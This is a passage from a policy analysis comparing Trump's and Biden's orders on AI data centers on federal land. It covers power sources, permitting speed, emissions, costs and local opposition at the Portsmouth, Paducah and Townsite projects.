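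The pledge applies wherever the companies build, not only on federal land. It is also much weaker than a lease term. Inside Climate News describes the promises as nonbinding, and the proclamation sets no penalty for breaking them.

On 23 July 2026, a year after signing the July order, Trump extended the pledge to utilities, developers and state officials. According to the EPA (2026), the pledge now covers 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Drew Maloney, head of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said that connecting data centers responsibly "creates win-wins in our communities" (White House, *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers*, 2026). The EPA also cites a January 2026 agreement with mid-Atlantic governors to add more than $15 billion of new baseload plants to the PJM grid,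 with data centers paying for the plants built for them.

Neither Trump's July order nor his pledge requires clean power. A company can keep the pledge by building a gas plant for its data center. Buying the output of an existing nuclear plant would give it clean power but add no supply. Biden's order required developers to pay their own costs and to secure clean power. Trump's pledge covers only the costs, and the financial support in his July order could leave taxpayers with some of the cost or risk.

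### Reactions in July 2025

Most groups responded to the Action Plan as a whole and said little about the order itself. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, thanked Trump in its *AI Action Plan Statement* and was pleased that the plan included many of the group's recommendations. The coalition also asked for more transmission lines and faster grid connections for new power sources, which easier data center permits would not provide.

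On 23 July Rich Nolan, president of the National Mining Association, welcomed the AI Action Plan's support for existing power plants as an acknowledgment that coal is "essential to U.S. AI leadership" (*Statement on White House AI Action Plan*, 2025). Around the time of Trump's energy summit earlier that month, Karen Harbert of the American Gas Association said gas could be the "backbone" of the energy system that AI needs (*AGA on President Trump's Innovation and Energy Summit*). In September Mike Sommers, head of the American Petroleum Institute, said AI's demand for power "completely" changed the politics of permitting, according to Axios' *Oil and gas lobby sees AI boost for 2025 permitting overhaul* (2025).

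Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group, told Plautz and Marshall that the Trump administration would "talk a game about energy abundance" while "creating scarcity." The Energy Department had dropped a conditional loan for the Grain Belt Express, a large power line meant to carry renewable energy east from the Great Plains, on the day of Trump's order.

Environmental groups objected to the fossil fuels and to the lighter reviews. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch called the plan a "thinly-veiled invitation" to the fossil fuel industry, Utility Dive reported. The Climate Action Campaign called it "irresponsible" on 24 July in *CAC on the Trump Administration's Irresponsible AI Action Plan* (2025). Alys Campaigne of the Southern Environmental Law Center said communities were asking for more information about data centers, and the center warned that the plan could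 reduce the information they receive.

Free-market groups had doubts too. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, did not want the Energy Department to "overshadow" private development. His colleague Paige Lambermont said that lasting permitting reform would need changes to the law. She was probably right, since a later president can revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

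### Is gas faster?

Allowing gas power would probably not speed up a data center that needs a new plant. In July 2025, Plautz and Marshall reported that a new gas plant would take at least five years because of supply-chain backlogs. A developer who started one on the day Trump signed the order would get power in mid-2030 at the earliest, two and a half years after Biden's target for full operation. Advanced nuclear and geothermal plants were also years from commercial use.

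Renewables are usually the quickest new plants to build, and wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of new US generation in 2024. That share also reflects cost and tax credits, so it is weaker evidence of speed than construction times would be. But in 2026 modeling by Newkirk and colleagues, off-grid solar and batteries were ready before off-grid gas at current waiting times. Technology companies were also still buying solar. Meta signed a contract for 600 MW from a Texas project in the week of the order.

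Gas does better in some situations. A developer who already has turbines on order can skip much of the wait. Gas plants are also compact, which matters at a site like Argonne's 110 acres. Powering the 1 GW data center proposed there with solar would take thousands of acres of panels, so most of the power would have to come from elsewhere and might have to wait for a grid connection. However, Rob Gramlich of the research firm Grid Strategies warned that favoring fossil plants in the connection queue could slow new power overall.

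The fastest option may be to keep an old coal or gas plant open, because nobody has to build anything. This is the fossil fuel industries' best argument for speed, but the option works only where such a plant can supply the data center, and it keeps some of the dirtiest plants running.

Federal policy has itself made renewables scarcer and slower to build. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast that Trump's 2025 tax law would cut additions of wind, solar and storage by 23 percent through 2030, or about 117 GW. On public land, permitting can take longer than a data center developer is willing to wait. Stevenson reports in *BLM advances solar project despite Trump's permitting squeeze* (2026) that BLM agreed in July 2026 to begin an environmental review of a Nevada solar farm and may not decide on the project until June 2028. Construction could not start before that decision.

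## What has been planned on federal land since July 2025

The best-documented plans for AI data centers on federal land are at Portsmouth in Ohio, Paducah in Kentucky and Townsite in Nevada. None of the three had opened by early December 2026, and companies can shrink, delay or drop a project long after announcing it. Biden's January 2025 order produced no projects to compare them with, and its 2027 schedule was never tested.

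| | Portsmouth, Ohio | Paducah, Kentucky | Townsite, Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Land** | Energy Department site and a larger area of private land | Energy Department site | Public land run by BLM |
| **Data center** | 10 GW | 1.8 GW | 167 MW |
| **Planned power** | 10 GW of new generation, at least 9.2 GW of it gas | 2 GW of gas and 2.6 GW of batteries | Grid connection, a 70 MW battery and backup generation |
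| **Planned opening** | First 800 MW in 2028, last buildings in 2032 | 2031 | Second quarter of 2028 |
| **Status** | Leases signed, permits pending | Planned | Approval frozen on appeal |
| **Would the planned power have met Biden's condition?** | No | No | No, though the condition did not cover data centers on public land |

### Portsmouth's federal and private land

Portsmouth is a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, a poor, rural part of southern Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is the developer of a data center campus there. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has signed leases for the whole campus. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a 10 GW data center, 10 GW of new generation and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. At full load, the campus would use nearly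 as much power as all six nuclear plants in Illinois can produce.

Most of the project will probably stand on private land next to the federal site, although officials presented it as a new use for federal land. In February 2026, an SB Energy subsidiary leased 189 acres of the federal site for the first data center building, according to the industry directory Baxtel (*SB Energy*). But when SB Energy applied for FAST-41 permitting help, it described the 10 GW complex as covering about 2,700 acres of private land beside the site. A spokesperson explained that 10 GW was the total for both pieces of land and that the company had not decided how to divide it between them (Forster 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). SB Energy has since told investors that it expects to put a "substantial majority" of the buildings outside the Energy Department's property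 (Salley 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*).

Accounts of the gas plant's location conflict, but private land looks more likely. Heatmap's *Trump to Permit Largest-Ever Gas Project in Just 7 Months* (2026) places the plant on federal land. However, SB Energy's FAST-41 application included gas plants in the private complex, and the company showed residents a map with the plant on land just south of the federal site.

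Biden's order attached the clean-power condition to the data center's lease, so the condition would have applied wherever the plant was located. It would have covered only the buildings on leased land. Salley's figures work out to 472 MW of computing equipment in each of the 17 buildings. If only the first building is on federal land, the condition would have covered about 6 percent of the campus.

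Supplying even that building with solar and batteries would take more than 2 GW of panels, assuming 460 MW of panels for each 100 MW of demand, and it would take more in Ohio because of the cloudy weather. SB Energy could have avoided the requirement by moving the building across the property line.

Japan agreed to provide $33.3 billion for the 9.2 GW of gas plants at Portsmouth as part of a trade deal that lowered US tariffs. The two governments could have agreed to finance clean plants instead, so the deal gave the federal government stronger leverage than Biden's order used.

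That money also makes Portsmouth poor evidence that developers prefer gas when free to choose. SB Energy began as a renewable-energy company, and in June 2026 it operated only solar power and batteries, about 2.2 GW in all, according to Latitude Media (2026).

### Speed

SB Energy plans to open the first 800 MW of the Portsmouth data center in 2028. Heatmap reports that this phase will rely mostly on the existing power infrastructure of AEP Ohio, the local utility. The first computers would therefore depend little on the new gas plant, which supports the view that data centers can get power fastest from existing supply.

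The gas plant could still start running sooner than skeptics expected. SB Energy wants the first 2 GW running by the end of 2028, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*. That would be less than three years after the March 2026 announcement, whereas Plautz and Marshall reported in 2025 that new gas plants take at least five years. SB Energy has already bought the turbines for the first phase, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Massive OH Project Has Its Turbines; Changes the Utica Gas Math* (2026), so a developer who joined the turbine waiting list today could not expect the same schedule.

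Federal permitting has moved quickly so far. SB Energy applied to the Army Corps of Engineers on 27 May for a permit for the project's effects on the site, and the project gained FAST-41 coverage on 16 June, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The administration aims to complete its environmental review in seven months, Heatmap reports. But SB Energy sought this help for the private land and requested no permitting support from the Energy Department, so it could have had the same treatment without a federal site.

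The gas plant also needs approval from Ohio's Power Siting Board, whose spokesman said state authority applies even on federal land, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*. The developers also propose a 33-mile gas pipeline. By late October they had a state authorization for stormwater during construction, but Salley found no record that every facility had received final approval.

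Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March, and in October SB Energy said it would start clearing land within weeks. But Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), in an automated summary of the company's 19 November stock-market filing, lists the Portsmouth capacity as contracted but not under construction.

Paducah's 2031 date is more than three years after Biden's target for full operation. Dropping the clean-power condition has not been enough to make large gas-powered campuses quick to build. But developers might have missed Biden's dates by just as much if his order had stayed in force.

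### Emissions

The first 1.7 GW of gas plants planned for Portsmouth could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) from Oil & Gas Watch, a news service run by an environmental group. The article does not give the operating assumptions behind this number.

Oil & Gas Watch's figure is probably a permit maximum. A BloombergNEF analyst estimated that the full 9.2 GW would emit about 19.4 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if it ran at 65 percent of capacity (Insurance Journal, 2026). At that rate, 1.7 GW would emit about 3.6 million metric tons. Running at full capacity all year would raise this to 5.5 million, still well below Oil & Gas Watch's figure. Less efficient turbines could account for much of the remaining gap. BloombergNEF assumed efficient combined-cycle plants throughout,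 while SB Energy plans to use some smaller, quick-starting turbines that burn more gas per unit of electricity.

Air permits are often based on what a plant could emit at full capacity, so the first phase will probably emit less than 9 million tons. But the plant might run for more of the year than BloombergNEF assumed, because a data center runs day and night.

For the whole 9.2 GW, the analysts' estimates are more reliable than a figure scaled up from the first phase. The research firm Rhodium Group put the total at 16.2 million metric tons, about what 3.8 million gasoline cars emit in a year. Capturing 90 percent of the carbon dioxide, as Biden's definition required, would cut BloombergNEF's estimate to less than 2 million metric tons. The Energy Department's announcement does not mention carbon capture.

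Gas plants also cause local pollution. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the first phase could release nearly 2,400 tons a year of pollutants, including those that form smog and soot. Pike County has the ninth-highest cancer rate of Ohio's 88 counties. Wind, solar or nuclear power would have spared residents most of this pollution, a benefit often missing from arguments about the climate.

Paducah's batteries alone don't bring its plan closer to Biden's, because batteries only store electricity. If gas plants charge them, the power is no cleaner than before. Supplying the data center with a steady 1.8 GW from gas would emit nearly 6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year at BloombergNEF's emission rate.

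The batteries could have been useful in a plan that did meet the condition. By the same average-day calculation, a 1.8 GW center needs about 8.3 GW of solar panels and 25 gigawatt-hours from storage each day. Batteries rated at 2.6 GW could supply that if they stored enough energy to run at full output for almost 10 hours. Paducah's developers would also have needed a lot of land for panels, most of it probably outside the federal site, and a way to get through cloudy weeks.

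### Costs for other customers

On cost, the Portsmouth deal looks more like Biden's policy. According to a Department of Energy (2026) fact sheet, SB Energy has promised to pay for the $4.2 billion of transmission and will agree with AEP on a separate electricity rate, under which the project pays for new plants and lines whether or not it uses them. SB Energy will also pay for faster cleanup of the old uranium plant. If these promises become binding contracts, they will protect ordinary customers from the most obvious costs.

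The department also says that spare power will go to the grid and lower people's bills. This is plausible in the opening phase, when 2 GW of gas plants would serve only 800 MW of data center demand, which could leave 1.2 GW for other customers. It is less clear where spare power would come from once a 10 GW data center is using 10 GW of generation. Whenever a large turbine needed repairs, the campus would have to cut its use, run backup equipment or draw on the grid.

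The gas plants' finances are less settled than the government's announcement suggests. SB Energy told investors that another SoftBank affiliate is developing the plants and that nobody has yet financed, built or contracted for them. Latitude Media and Heatmap report that the federal government will own the plants. If it does, taxpayers could carry some of the risk that OpenAI will need less power than it expects, although working plants would still be useful to the grid.

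Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, told Inside Climate News that the financing could prove "a house of cards" if the project fell short. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the rent on the first nine buildings while also supplying the computing equipment. Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, reports that energy analysts saw more risks than potential benefits. One risk is that gas prices swing sharply. A plant this large would also add to demand for gas, which could raise household heating bills, and a promise to pay for power lines would not offset that increase.

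Using federal land also has a local cost. Forster notes that SB Energy will pay no property tax on the Energy Department's part of the site. The company has promised $40 million for surrounding communities, but property tax on buildings worth billions of dollars could have raised far more over 20 years.

### Other Energy Department sites and military bases

In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four sites, which did not include Portsmouth: Paducah, Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory.

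The government had earlier sought clean power at Savannah River as a goal in itself. Ten months before Biden signed Executive Order 14141, the Department of Energy's *Carbon Pollution-Free Electricity Project(s) at the Savannah River Site* (2024) invited companies to propose carbon-free power projects on the land. A data center there could in principle have bought power from such a project, provided the plant was new and produced enough electricity at the right hours.

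Under Trump's order, the power source for data centers at Oak Ridge, Idaho and the military bases depends on what developers propose and what each agency accepts, so choosing a site or inviting bids does not settle it.

### Townsite's approval and appeal

Townsite is far smaller than Portsmouth, but it is the first data center BLM has approved on public land. The developer, Townsite Solar 2, planned a solar farm with batteries on land owned by Boulder City, Nevada, and won federal approval for it in 2023. In 2025 it added a data center to the plan. KUNR (2026) reports that the city council refused to let the data center proceed unless the company restarted its application.

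On 26 June 2026, BLM approved the data center on 88.5 acres of federal land several miles to the south. BLM relied on the unbuilt solar farm's environmental review, which covered a different site. *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026) reports that BLM held no public comment period.

The data center would take power from the grid through a high-voltage line, with a 70 MW battery and backup generators on site. Its plans do not include a solar farm. The battery could supply less than half of the 167 MW load, and only until it ran down. To meet a condition like Biden's, the company would have had to contract for new clean power elsewhere or build something like its original solar farm alongside the data center.

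The Interior Board of Land Appeals froze BLM's approval on 1 September in response to an appeal by the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club's local chapter. The losing side could still challenge the board's final decision in federal court. On 2 December, KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as a proposal under legal and environmental scrutiny after the board's ruling. The freeze appears to still be in force. The developer had hoped to start building in the first quarter of 2027.

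BLM's shortcut has therefore not saved any time yet. A new environmental assessment with a comment period would have taken longer in June, but the resulting approval might have survived an appeal.

### Opposition to any data center on public land

Cleaner electricity would not satisfy everyone who objects to Townsite. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Challenges Public Lands Data Center in Nevada*, the group's Patrick Donnelly accuses the administration of "giving away our public lands to hedge funds for data centers". Townsite's backer, Skylar Capital Management, is an investment firm. Donnelly's complaint is about who gets to use public land, so it would apply even if the data center ran entirely on solar power.

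Olivia Tanager of the Sierra Club chapter fears Townsite will become "the blueprint for data centers across public lands in the West", according to Our Public Lands and Waters' *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands* (2026). Residents have rallied against the project, and a city official described a "vocal outcry" to Field & Stream.

Water is another concern in the desert, and no rule about electricity would settle it. Google's data center in nearby Henderson used at least 205 million gallons for cooling in 2024, according to Las Vegas Weekly. Townsite may not need as much, because the regional water authority has since banned that type of cooling for new data centers.

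Other critics want the public consulted more than they want a ban. On 8 July, less than two weeks after the approval, Representative Dina Titus sent BLM a letter demanding "robust public consultation" on data centers on public land (Titus, 2026). Boulder City may also lose much of the $3.6 million in early revenue that the developer had told it to expect if the center went on city land. Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, has said that a tax break for the company's solar project cannot transfer to the data center, according to the Nevada Governor's Office.

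The government replies that data centers are a legitimate use of public land. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) says the approval fits Trump's July order and reflects the "growing role of public lands" in supporting technology and economic growth, alongside responsible stewardship. Townsite's small size helps the government's case, since it would occupy less than a millionth of BLM's land. The site is also near an existing solar farm, and BLM already lets companies use public land for mines, pipelines and power plants.

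This is a decent answer to people who think public land should never host a data center, but a poor one to Boulder City. Its council declined to give the project quick approval on city land, and BLM then approved it nearby without asking for public comments. The project's small size is also less reassuring if the first approval sets the pattern for many more.

Pike County has reacted very differently. More than 100 people came to SB Energy's first open house, and Inside Climate News saw no sign of organized opposition. Gina Doyle, a retired health worker who opposes the project, said it had almost no outspoken local opponents. She attributed this to loyalty to the old uranium plant, where almost everyone had worked or was close to someone who had. Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, thought the jobs and investment outweighed the risks, though he wanted to know what would happen to the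 buildings if the business failed.

The quiet response in Pike County does not necessarily mean that residents consent to the project. Many at the open house were only starting to grasp its size, and one couple had already refused an offer for their home. Still, Pike County has accepted an enormous gas plant more calmly than Boulder City has accepted a much smaller data center with no large power plant attached. This contrast suggests that local support depends more on an area's history and need for work than on whether the power is clean.

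BLM will face the same dispute elsewhere, since it is considering at least 12 data center proposals. Developers may abandon some of them without a dispute. Clearway, best known for renewable energy, changed a planned solar farm on public land to a gas plant and data center, and later withdrew the proposal.
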